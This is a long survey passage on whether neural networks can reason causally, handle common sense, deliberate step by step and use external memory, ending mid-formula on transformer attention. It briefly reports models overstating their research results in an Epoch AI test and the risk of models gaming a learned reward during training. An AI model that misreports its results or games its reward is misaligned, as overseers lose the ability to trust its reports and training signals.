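Experiments leave some questions open too. Suppose half the patients in a randomised trial survive, whether or not they are treated. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save the half who would otherwise have died and kill the half who would otherwise have lived. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether a treated patient who died would have lived without the treatment.

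The theorem does not rule out learning about causes from observation. It means that one also needs assumptions, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out. In the drug example, suppose one knows that doctors decide by blood pressure and otherwise at random, and that the drug does not affect blood pressure. One can then compare patients whose blood pressure is alike. About 24% of the population have high blood pressure, and all of those who take the drug survive. Among the other 76%, only 1.6% of those who take it do. The survival rate if everyone took the drug is therefore

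0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 ≈ 0.25

which is the right answer, without any experiment.

### From the theorem to deep learning

Pearl described deep learning as curve fitting. In his interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, he said that networks fit elaborate functions to a cloud of points, and that even infinite data could not show whether A causes B or B causes A. He expected networks to be essential parts of hybrid systems built around causal models, but he thought the limits of the data-only approach were a matter of theory, "not opinion".

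The theorem applies to any learner that has only observations, whether it is a neural network, a program made of symbols and rules, or a person standing in the street outside the two houses. It therefore can't show that deep learning is worse at causal reasoning than another method with the same data and assumptions. Pearl argues that people do better because they are born with a mental template for causes and learn by playing with things. The template is a starting assumption and play is a source of data, and a network could in principle have both.

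In 2018, some networks were already learning from the results of actions. DeepMind's Atari player chose its own moves and observed what followed, and Bareinboim's team place reinforcement learning at the level of doing. Pearl replied to Ford that such a system learns only about actions it has seen, and could not predict the effects of banning cigarettes. He later said that a chess machine that had tried two moves could infer nothing about a third. That claim is too strong, because AlphaGo judged moves in positions it had never encountered, although it had the rules of Go to help it. The cigarette ban is a better example, because a system cannot learn its effects by practising it.

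Researchers in deep learning also took the problem seriously before GPT-3. In 2019 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a way for networks to learn the direction of cause and effect by gradient descent. For example, altitude affects temperature, so a network that has learned how temperature depends on altitude only has to learn the new mix of altitudes when it moves from data on a flat country to data on a mountainous one. A network that predicts altitude from temperature has to relearn that relation as well. The first network therefore adapts faster, and the speed of adaptation can serve as a training signal for finding the causal direction. The same year, Bernhard Schölkopf argued in *Causality for Machine Learning* that many of the field's hard problems, such as transfer to new conditions, were really about causes, and Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues showed that a network could learn causal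 reasoning through reinforcement learning on many small problems, without having it built in.

### Text and Pearl's change of mind

Pearl's argument was weakest for text, the domain in which language models were about to succeed. Besides passive measurements, text includes reports of experiments, explanations of why machines failed, and arguments about what would have happened if a general had attacked a day earlier. If two lamps always light together, one possible explanation is a sensor that turns on the second when the first lights. A single sentence reporting that someone switched on the first lamp and the second stayed dark is enough to rule that out.

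In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl whether AI was still at the level of seeing, the lowest rung of his ladder of causation. Pearl said that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore", because the training data are text and text can contain information from the higher levels. He had asked ChatGPT about his firing squad example. It first digressed, for instance into the danger of shooting people, but after several prompts it gave an answer he graded A+.

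Pearl still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He said that a user who asked about a problem with the same structure, such as inoculations, would have to prompt it from scratch because "it won't generalize". The interview includes no test of this claim. According to a summary of a later conversation, *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, he called the output of language models a "salad of rumors" and distinguished between learning from the causal models in human writing and learning causes from data alone.

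That distinction is sound, but accepting it means giving up most of the original forecast. Pearl had argued that machines needed causal tools to answer questions about actions and alternatives, and a model trained to predict text now answered some of them. The philosophers Wu and Yu similarly conclude in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that GPT-4 refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, but that his causal models still have theoretical value and that giving machines a causal inference engine is still a good idea.

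### Learning how to experiment

Reading about causes would be of limited use to a model that could only repeat what it had read. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether a network could learn from records of other people's experiments how to find causes by doing its own. They built small worlds of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed every round. In each round the player could first set variables and watch the results, and then had to make one chosen variable as large as possible.

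A transformer learned only by imitating an expert that set each variable in turn and then used the results. In every training round, variable D had no effect on variable E, even indirectly. In the test rounds, E depended most strongly on D or on a variable that acted through D. The network ran its own experiments, found the new link, and received close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more often than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had changed the target most or relying on correlations.

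Lampinen's team also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text. In the task, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties secretly determined the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the properties mattered. Chinchilla could then handle a case where the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

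None of this contradicts the hierarchy theorem, because the expert's records contain interventions and the network could intervene for itself in the test. When it could only observe, it failed to work out the causes. It had learned a method for finding causes from passive data, which is an answer to Pearl's claim that a system trained on observed data could not reason about experiments. However, the worlds were tiny and the expert's experiments were nearly ideal. The team had also selected Chinchilla's examples because they worked well on the two familiar properties.

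### What a robust agent must know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent which makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The closer its decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices, as the lamp example illustrates. Suppose someone forces the first lamp on with probability p and off otherwise. An agent that knows p but sees neither lamp must bet on whether the second is on. With the sensor, the second lamp is on with probability p, so a good agent switches its bet from "off" to "on" as p rises above one half. With the timer, the probability is one half regardless of p, so the agent has no reason to switch. An observer can therefore tell from the bets alone which house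 the agent believes it is in.

This result supports Pearl's view that general intelligence needs causal knowledge, at least if general intelligence includes adapting to such changes. It counts against the idea that engineers have to build the knowledge in, because it holds for any design and any kind of training. It does not show that present models have such knowledge. The proof covers only agents that can cope with changes to every relevant variable in their environment, and only decisions that do not affect that environment, such as a diagnosis or a bet. No agent can learn to be this robust from training data that leave the causes ambiguous. A later paper by Richens and others, *General agents contain world models* (2025), suggests that different abilities may require different amounts of causal knowledge.

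### Recalling causes and inferring them

Amit Sharma, who studies causality at Microsoft, says in the company's *The future of causal reasoning with Emre Kiciman and Amit Sharma* that he felt "quite smug" when ChatGPT came out, because he knew causality required data from interventions, which language models did not have. In 2023 he, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues published tests of such models in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*. One task was to say which of two quantities, such as altitude and temperature, affects the other. The best score was 97%, 13 points above earlier methods. On counterfactual questions about short scenarios, the best score was 92%, a gain of 20 points.

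The comparison on pairs of variables was unequal, because earlier methods had to infer which variable caused the other from columns of numbers, without information about what the numbers measured. A language model is given the variables' names and can use facts from its training, such as that mountain tops are cold. This is useful, since scientists also start from what they know, but it is different from discovering a cause from data.

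In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) describe a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem. One can learn that altitude affects temperature from measurements and causal assumptions, or from a Wikipedia article that already states it. They conjecture that language models succeed only in the second way, by picking up correlations between statements about causes, and so recite causal knowledge without understanding it. In their tests, the models available at the time were weak even at reciting it.

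The conjecture explains why a model can be right about altitude but wrong about things people often misreport. But the paper's abstract also says that language models "cannot be causal", which neither the conjecture nor the tests establish. People can apply causal ideas they learned from text to new cases, and Lampinen and colleagues showed that Chinchilla sometimes could too.

A test that separates recall from inference needs questions whose answers nobody has written down. CLadder, a test from 2023, has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. Its developers started with causal graphs, computed the right answers with a program, and then translated the problems into English, as *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) notes that a model has to extract the causal relations from the text and then apply the rules of causal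 inference, much as in the calculation for the drug. GPT-4 got about 62% right, and about 70% with a prompt that led it through the steps, compared with about 50% for guessing.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 problems in which a model is told which variables correlate and must work out what causes what. Familiar facts give almost no help. In some cases, correlations plus assumptions settle the question. Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and there are no hidden variables. If C caused both A and B, or if A influenced B through C, then A and B would normally correlate too. So A and B must both cause C.

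Seventeen language models did little better than chance on these problems. Fine-tuning helped, but the trained models failed again when Jin and colleagues renamed the variables or reworded the questions. They had learned the style of the problems rather than the logic. This failure of inference supports the critics' view of the models of 2023, but it is weak evidence of a permanent limit, because each problem is a finite logic exercise that contains everything needed to solve it. It would be surprising if models that can now prove open conjectures could not learn to do such exercises.

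In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) likewise judged that models could answer causal questions from existing knowledge, like an expert in many fields, but could not yet discover new causal knowledge satisfactorily. According to *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (2024), one study found that even the most advanced language models did worse than classic methods at learning causes, while another found that GPT-4's suggestions improved the causal graphs that an algorithm derived from data. The two results are compatible if the model contributes what people already know and the algorithm finds what is new in the data.

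### Tests from 2026

Newer tests focus on interventions and counterfactuals, where models still do worse than on simpler causal questions. *METER* (2026) tests all three levels of causal reasoning within a given context. People scored 95.8% at identifying causes, 92.8% on interventions and 91.0% on counterfactuals, so they too found the higher levels a little harder. Models without special training in reasoning did about as well as reasoning models at identifying causes, but fell behind on interventions and counterfactuals, where Pearl expected the most trouble. Larger models generally did better, though the gain varied by level.

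*Better Think Thrice* (2026) offers an explanation for the remaining weakness similar to Pearl's original argument. It treats a counterfactual question as an intervention on an ordinary one, and argues that because models learn only from factual cases, they can approximate only the factual part of what they would need to know. But training text also contains many hypothetical cases, and the argument doesn't explain why reasoning models would do better than others. The argument better describes a model that has had too little practice with altered questions than one that could never learn to answer them.

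The hardest of these tests may be WhatIfBench, which *The Illusion of What If* introduced in August 2026. Its open-ended questions cover science, the humanities and social science, sometimes in combination, and require a model to trace the consequences of a false premise through many interacting causes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second on both main measures, but all the models were far from perfect. Both leaders now have more capable successors. The scores are harder to interpret than those on CLadder, where a program computes the right answer, because nobody can observe how a counterfactual history would have turned out.

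## Common sense and step-by-step reasoning

In 2018 Marcus repeated three questions that he and Ernest Davis had used in a 2015 review of common-sense reasoning. The questions were whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. People can answer these without training because they can combine facts from unrelated parts of life. Marcus thought that deep learning had little to offer on such problems, and that they needed "entirely different sorts of tools" alongside it. Other researchers made the related prediction that networks, though good at fast recognition, would need something more for slow, deliberate thought.

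Any current chatbot can answer Marcus's three questions, as well as variations that nobody has published, such as whether a raincoat would make a better salad than the shirt. So deep learning could do much more than Marcus thought. But a few right answers do not show how much common sense a model has, and the best-known attempt to measure it went wrong.

### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test based on pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972. Because the two sentences are otherwise identical, a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right for only one of them. A program with no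 knowledge of things like trophies and suitcases should therefore score about 50% when given one sentence from each pair at random.

*The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reports the results of the only contest, held in 2016. The first round had 60 pronoun problems that were easier to collect than real schemas, mostly from existing books and articles, and the second would have used real schemas. A program needed at least 90% in both rounds to win $25,000. People scored above 90% on the first-round problems. The best of the six programs scored 58%, even after the organisers corrected for a punctuation fault in the input files, so none reached the second round. The best program used neural networks, but most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge and did no better than chance, so the failure was not limited to deep learning.

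Three years later the test was nearly solved. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports scores of 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November on a standard set of 273 sentences, compared with about 95% for people. Both scores came from transformers trained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned on pronoun problems. GPT-3 then scored between 88% and 90% without fine-tuning, according to its developers.

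Kocijan and his co-authors, who included Marcus and two of the test's developers, concluded that machines had beaten the test without acquiring common sense. One reason was that some of the answers can be found by word association. In a sentence about a tree that crashes through a roof, the "it" in "Now I have to get it repaired" must be the roof, because people often talk about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees. But only 37 of the 273 sentences had this fault. A program that got all 37 right and guessed at the rest would score about 57%, so this simple kind of association cannot explain a score of 90%.

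Their other reasons are stronger. A model fine-tuned on pronouns may be able to use the fact that large things do not fit into small ones only when resolving a pronoun, and not when planning how to load a van. Another team found that scores fell significantly when it removed unfair advantages from the training and scoring. The schemas also cover little of everyday life, with almost nothing on crafts, farming or what people know about each other's beliefs. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever ways to solve this one type of problem without solving the problem of understanding.

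Kocijan and colleagues admitted they had wrongly assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun means, a machine would have to do the same. The test is therefore weak evidence for either side. As possible replacements, they suggested having a system answer open questions about a long document or carry out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models now do both routinely. By that standard they have a good deal of common sense, though they may not be as reliable as a person. Davis observed in 2021 that AI was more likely to make a mistake about a pot being knocked off a counter than about whether machines can be conscious.

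### Bengio's System 2

Yoshua Bengio discussed deliberate thought in a December 2019 keynote at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). The slides, Bengio (2019), *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, use terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast, intuitive and unconscious, and lets a driver chat while following a familiar road home. System 2 is slow and sequential, and people can put its steps into words. The same driver needs System 2 in a strange city and will ask the passenger to stop talking. Bengio classed the deep learning of the time as System 1 and hoped that future deep learning would be capable of System 2 thinking.

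He disagreed with two groups of people. According to a transcript, Coconote's *Exploration of System 2 Recognition in Artificial Intelligence*, he did not share the view that it might be enough to "just get a bigger brain", with more data, larger models and faster computers. But he also rejected the idea of starting afresh or going back to classical AI, which he thought had trouble with uncertainty and with searching efficiently through possibilities. His forecast was of a limit to scaling, and he expected an extended form of deep learning to overcome it. The slides propose these extensions:

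| Component | Idea |
|---|---|
| An attention bottleneck | Select a few items from a large "unconscious" state and reason about only those |
| A sparse factor graph | Store knowledge as many small relations between a few concepts each, such as "if I drop the ball, it will fall" |
| Meta-learning | Train a network to adapt quickly when conditions change |
| Causal discovery | Assume that most changes come from an action on a few causes, and use the changes to find those causes |
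| Recombinable modules | Let small specialised networks work together in new combinations |

Bengio had introduced the first two in *The Consciousness Prior* (2017). The bottleneck was the most developed part of the plan, because attention already worked well in translation and in the transformer.

### Writing out the steps

The first big improvement in reasoning came from having models write out a chain of thought, which needed no new components. A transformer does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so a model that answers at once must fit the whole solution into that calculation. Writing out the steps lets it read each intermediate result back and build on it.

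*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed how much it could help to include the working in a prompt's examples. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the examples gave only final answers, the model answered 27. When they also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, eight worked examples more than doubled the scores of the largest models in two families, GPT and PaLM.

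Wei's team also tested why writing out the steps helped. Having the model write a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra computation but no steps, made almost no difference. Putting the reasoning after the answer, which should still have helped the model draw on relevant knowledge, also made almost no difference. To improve, the model had to write the steps first and use them to reach its answer.

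The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues also noted that increasing size alone had not been enough for good results in arithmetic or common-sense reasoning. Scale therefore mattered a great deal, but most of its benefit did not show until people changed how they used the models.

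### Rewarding correct answers

The next advance was to train models to reason well instead of only prompting them to. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which learned to improve its chain of thought through reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI gave few details of the training, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

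DeepSeek started with a language model that had been through prediction training and gave it problems with known answers. One training step went as follows:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, or 512 in all. It picks tokens partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For coding problems, the program runs the code on test cases. (DeepSeek also rewarded solutions for following a set format, which this example leaves out.)
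3. For each solution, the program computes an advantage, which is how much better it did than the other solutions to the same problem.
4. Gradient descent makes the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those in solutions with a negative advantage less probable. Two limits stop the model from changing too much at once.

The advantage of solution *i*, with reward rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

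where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.6. A rare success thus counts for more than a common one. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the model gets no useful signal from that problem. The method can only build on a model that already succeeds some of the time, which helps to explain why it came after large-scale prediction training and did not replace it.

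DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps, or about 5.3 million solutions. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, often after writing "wait". DeepSeek did not reward these habits directly, but they became more common because solutions that contained them were more often right. The model had probably met similar reasoning in its training text, so reinforcement may have selected and refined the habits instead of creating them.

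### Whether this is System 2

A reasoning model uses the same network, with the same weights, to produce both a quick answer and a long chain of thought, with no separate system for deliberate thought. Gradient descent trains it throughout. Each token comes from a fast calculation of the kind Bengio assigned to System 1. The sequence of tokens resembles System 2, as the network takes one small step at a time and writes it in words.

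Bengio accepted the comparison. In a *Financial Times* article, *AI can learn to think before it speaks* (2024), he described o1 as having "internal deliberation" and thought there was a chance AI was about to close the gap to human-level reasoning. He also called the extra time spent on answers a new form of computational scaling. OpenAI had found that o1 kept improving with both more reinforcement learning and more time to reason, so scaling worked again once the method had changed.

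His 2019 forecast was therefore broadly right that bigger datasets and models were not enough by themselves and that the remedy would be an extension of deep learning. He was less accurate about the components it would need. Attention was essential, but the transformer already had it. DeepSeek's method uses no explicit factor graph, causal discovery or training objective for fast adaptation. A defender of the plan could argue that large networks learn something equivalent internally, but engineers did not have to design it.

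Bengio still saw one gap in 2024, which was long-term planning. That gap has narrowed considerably, since models now often finish day-long software projects.

### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, the new method has gone from AIME problems, which have numerical answers, to gold-medal performances at the 2025 olympiad, which required complete proofs. Olympiad problems are still exercises, however, and the people who set them already know the solutions.

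In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which was still open. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. How much of the idea was theirs is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told Live Science that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result that needs no outside force. They found it with a great deal of help from AI.

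The same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, sets a tight bound on the error in a formula mathematicians use to estimate how many primes lie below any given number. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

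The proof is 17 million lines long and written in the formal language Lean. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more than people have ever written in the language. The next day, independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm that every step was valid. No human-readable version exists. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

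These results refute the view that networks trained by prediction and reinforcement can only recognise patterns and cannot reason through a hard problem. They are weaker evidence on whether machines reason as people do. Bengio pictured System 2 as working with a few concepts at a time, in a way a person could explain in words, and nobody can yet explain this proof that way.

### Long puzzles

The best-known evidence on the other side came from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty could be increased in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

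On easy puzzles, the reasoning models did no better than similar models that answered without reasoning. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds failed completely on hard ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. Shojaee's team took these results as a sign of basic limits in how the models reasoned.

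Alex Lawsen replied, partly as a joke, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with Claude. One objection is decisive for another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross a river. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Apple counted the models' answers as failures. Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space to write their moves, and that they could solve a large Tower of Hanoi if asked for a program that prints the moves.

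The token limit explains only some of the failures. At about ten tokens per move, 15 discs would take over 300,000 tokens, far more than the limit of 64,000, but ten discs would take only about 10,000. Small errors adding up over a thousand moves may better explain the failures at ten discs. When asked for a program, the models showed that they knew the procedure, but not that they could carry it out unaided. Apple's results were thus good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long routine tasks, but weak evidence that they could not reason. The proofs of 2026 make a general collapse on hard problems very unlikely.

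### Open-ended research

More recent evidence of a limit comes from testing whether models can do research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results show little about whether they could have invented it.

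*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and researchers may be hard to satisfy on a subject they have studied themselves. Even so, the rejections fit Epoch AI's finding that the agents could run experiments but were much worse at turning them into a sound new result.

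*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The training method gives a reason to expect this gap. DeepSeek used simple rules to check answers because models learn to exploit a reward based on another network's judgement, but no simple rule can determine whether a research question is worth asking or an essay is insightful. DeepSeek did use another network's judgements to make its model more helpful, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage, because longer training risked the model gaming the reward.

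But being checkable is only part of the explanation. Epoch AI could measure exactly how well each new training method worked, and the models still fell far short. One difference from mathematics is that a proof checker can test a step in a moment, so a model can try huge numbers of ideas, while each new training method needs an expensive experiment. A researcher who can run only a few experiments has to judge in advance which ideas are worth testing, and a model that learned from millions of quick checks may have had little practice at that.

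## External memory for neural networks

A language model can keep its intermediate results by writing out a chain of thought. Between about 2014 and 2017, several research groups expected networks to need a separate, purpose-built memory for this. The network would read from and write to this memory much as a processor uses RAM.

One reason was that recurrent networks had trouble with long sentences. A translation network summarised each sentence as a list of numbers, and the list was the same length whether the sentence had 5 words or 50. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this fixed length was a bottleneck. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such networks get sharply worse as sentences get longer.

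Recurrent networks also use the same parts for storage and calculation. Doubling the number of units that hold information roughly quadruples the number of weights, because the units all connect to each other. New information also tends to displace old information. ITPro's *Google DeepMind just learned to read the London Underground map* quotes Alex Graves of DeepMind as saying that an ordinary network will at some point overwrite what it holds and "essentially forget it". The standard recurrent design, long short-term memory (LSTM), has gates that protect stored values, but it still keeps those values inside the network.

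A third reason for adding external memory was to handle variables. A program can multiply *x* by *y* whatever their values, because it looks up the contents of two addresses. Fodor and Pylyshyn had complained in 1988 that networks could not attach a value to a role in this way, and DeepMind's memory systems were partly an answer to them. Bengio took a similar view of memory. *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine* (2016), which he co-wrote, describes a set of complex tasks that often require an explicit external memory.

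With the right weights, recurrent networks can in principle carry out any procedure a computer can, including such tasks. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) accepted this in *Neural Turing Machines* but argued that what is possible in principle is not always simple in practice. Their forecast was about what gradient descent could easily find.

### The Neural Turing Machine

A Neural Turing Machine has a neural network, the controller, and a table of numbers, the memory. Each row of the table is a slot, and M(i) is the list of numbers in slot i. At each step the controller can read and write:

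1. It outputs a key k, which is a list of numbers to look for, and a strength β. The machine measures the similarity K between the key and each slot (the cosine of the angle between them) and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1:

   w(i) = exp(β K[k, M(i)]) / Σⱼ exp(β K[k, M(j)])

2. The result of a read is the weighted sum of all the slots:

   r = Σᵢ w(i) M(i)

3. A write starts by erasing. The controller outputs a list e of numbers between 0 and 1, and each slot shrinks in proportion to its weight (multiplying number by number):

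   M′(i) = M(i) × (1 − w(i) e)

4. It then adds new content, a:

   M(i) = M′(i) + w(i) a

Suppose the memory has three slots, the key is (1, 0) and β is 4.

| Slot | Contents | Similarity to key | exp(4 × similarity) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 54.6 | 0.820 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.015 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 11.0 | 0.165 |

The read returns 0.820 × (1, 0) + 0.015 × (0, 1) + 0.165 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (0.92, 0.15). That is close to slot 1, with a little of slot 3 mixed in. With β at 20, slot 1 would get over 99.9% of the weight. Writes also blend values. If slot 3 has a write weight of 0.5, with e = (1, 1) and a = (0, 1), then it changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.9), halfway between its old contents and the added vector.

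Each read returns a weighted sum of the memory slots, which makes every step differentiable, so gradient descent can train the whole system. If a read returned exactly one slot, a slight change to the key would usually have no effect and occasionally switch the read to another slot, so there would be no useful gradient.

The controller can also shift its weights to neighbouring slots, which lets it step through a list in order. It used this ability in the copying test, which required it to reproduce a sequence of random eight-bit patterns. After training on sequences of up to 20 patterns, the machine copied 50 with few mistakes. At 120 it wrongly repeated one pattern, which pushed everything after it back by one place. An LSTM failed on sequences slightly longer than 20. The machine had learned to write each pattern to the next slot, return to the start and read them back, much as a programmer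 would do it. But when it had to copy a sequence a given number of times, it could not keep track of the number of repeats beyond about ten, so it had not learned a general rule for every part of its tasks.

### Memory networks and the differentiable neural computer

Researchers at Facebook built memory networks to answer questions about short texts. They tested the networks on bAbI, a set of 20 types of artificial question with a vocabulary of under 200 words. In one story, Sam picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops it, and the question is where the apple is.

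The first memory networks needed labels showing which sentences mattered. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, removed that requirement by using weighted sums. Their network stores each sentence as a list of numbers, compares the question with all of them, and adds the result to the question before looking again. If the question is where Sam dropped the apple, the network can find the sentence about dropping it on one look and the sentence about where Sam was on the next. On questions that need two facts, the error rate was 62% with one look and about 16% with two. With 10,000 training examples for each type of question, the best version got 4.2% of answers wrong overall, compared with 3.2% for a memory network trained with the labels.

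*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, *Nature*, 2016) described DeepMind's differentiable neural computer, which fixed several faults of the Neural Turing Machine. It could free memory slots it no longer needed, find unused ones, and record the order in which it had filled slots. One such network, trained on all 20 types of bAbI question, got 3.8% of answers wrong, compared with 7.5% for the best earlier network trained the same way.

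It also learned to follow connections in random networks of points. Without further training, it read a list of connections between stations in central London and followed seven-step directions correctly 98.8% of the time. It found the shortest route for only 55.3% of four-step journeys. The best LSTM in an extensive search averaged 37% accuracy on the first and easiest lesson in following directions after almost two million examples.

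The memory in these experiments had at most 512 slots. Graves and colleagues expected real-world data to need thousands or millions, and thought such systems should be able to keep acquiring knowledge without changing their weights.

### Why they were slow and hard to train

Each read or write involved every slot, so the computation per step grew with the size of the memory. Training also needed a copy of the whole memory at every step to compute the gradients. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) found that training a Neural Turing Machine with 64,000 slots on a sequence of 100 steps took 29 gibibytes of computer memory. With a million slots, one forward and backward pass took 12 seconds. They cut this to 7 milliseconds by reading only the few slots most similar to the key and using a fast approximate search to find them.

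Training was also unreliable. Collier and Beel (2018) reported in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* that DeepMind had published no code for the machine, and that some outside implementations failed during training when their gradients stopped being valid numbers. The starting contents of the memory could also decide the outcome. Filling the memory with a tiny constant worked on the copying test, but filling it with random numbers did not solve the test in the time allowed. Five of the seven implementations they examined had used random numbers.

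The table gives bAbI error rates for systems trained on all 20 task types together. The averages are over several runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

| System | Best run | Average run |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end memory network (2015) | 7.5% | – |
| Differentiable neural computer (2016) | 3.8% | 16.7% |
| Rae and colleagues' sparse version (2016) | 2.9% | 6.4% |
| Recurrent entity network (2016) | 7.4% | 9.7% |
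| Franke and colleagues' version (2018) | 2.8% | 3.2% |

The headline figure of 3.8% was far better than the result of a typical run. Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, found that in failed runs the memory had almost no influence on the answer. The controller had a direct connection to the output and learned to answer without the memory, which at first supplied only noise. Randomly blocking part of that connection during training forced the controller to use the memory and made the results much more consistent.

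bAbI itself was a limited test. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (2016) reported solving all 20 types with only 20 memory slots, but with a separate network for each type. On one type, a system could get over half the answers right by counting colour words and guessing. On real news articles, Franke and colleagues reached 69.8%, well below the 77.9% of the best system designed for the task. Rae and colleagues had already written in 2016 that networks with external memory had had limited success in the real world.

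### Attention as a memory

Attention grew out of the same idea. Bahdanau's translation network kept a list of numbers for each word of the source sentence and took a weighted sum of those lists for each word it produced. Sukhbaatar and colleagues likened their network's memory to this mechanism. The transformer then made attention the main way information moves between words.

For each token, a transformer computes a query q, a key k and a value v by multiplying the token's current list of numbers by three learned tables of weights. In a language model, the output for token t is

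wᵢ = exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ · kⱼ / √d)

output = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

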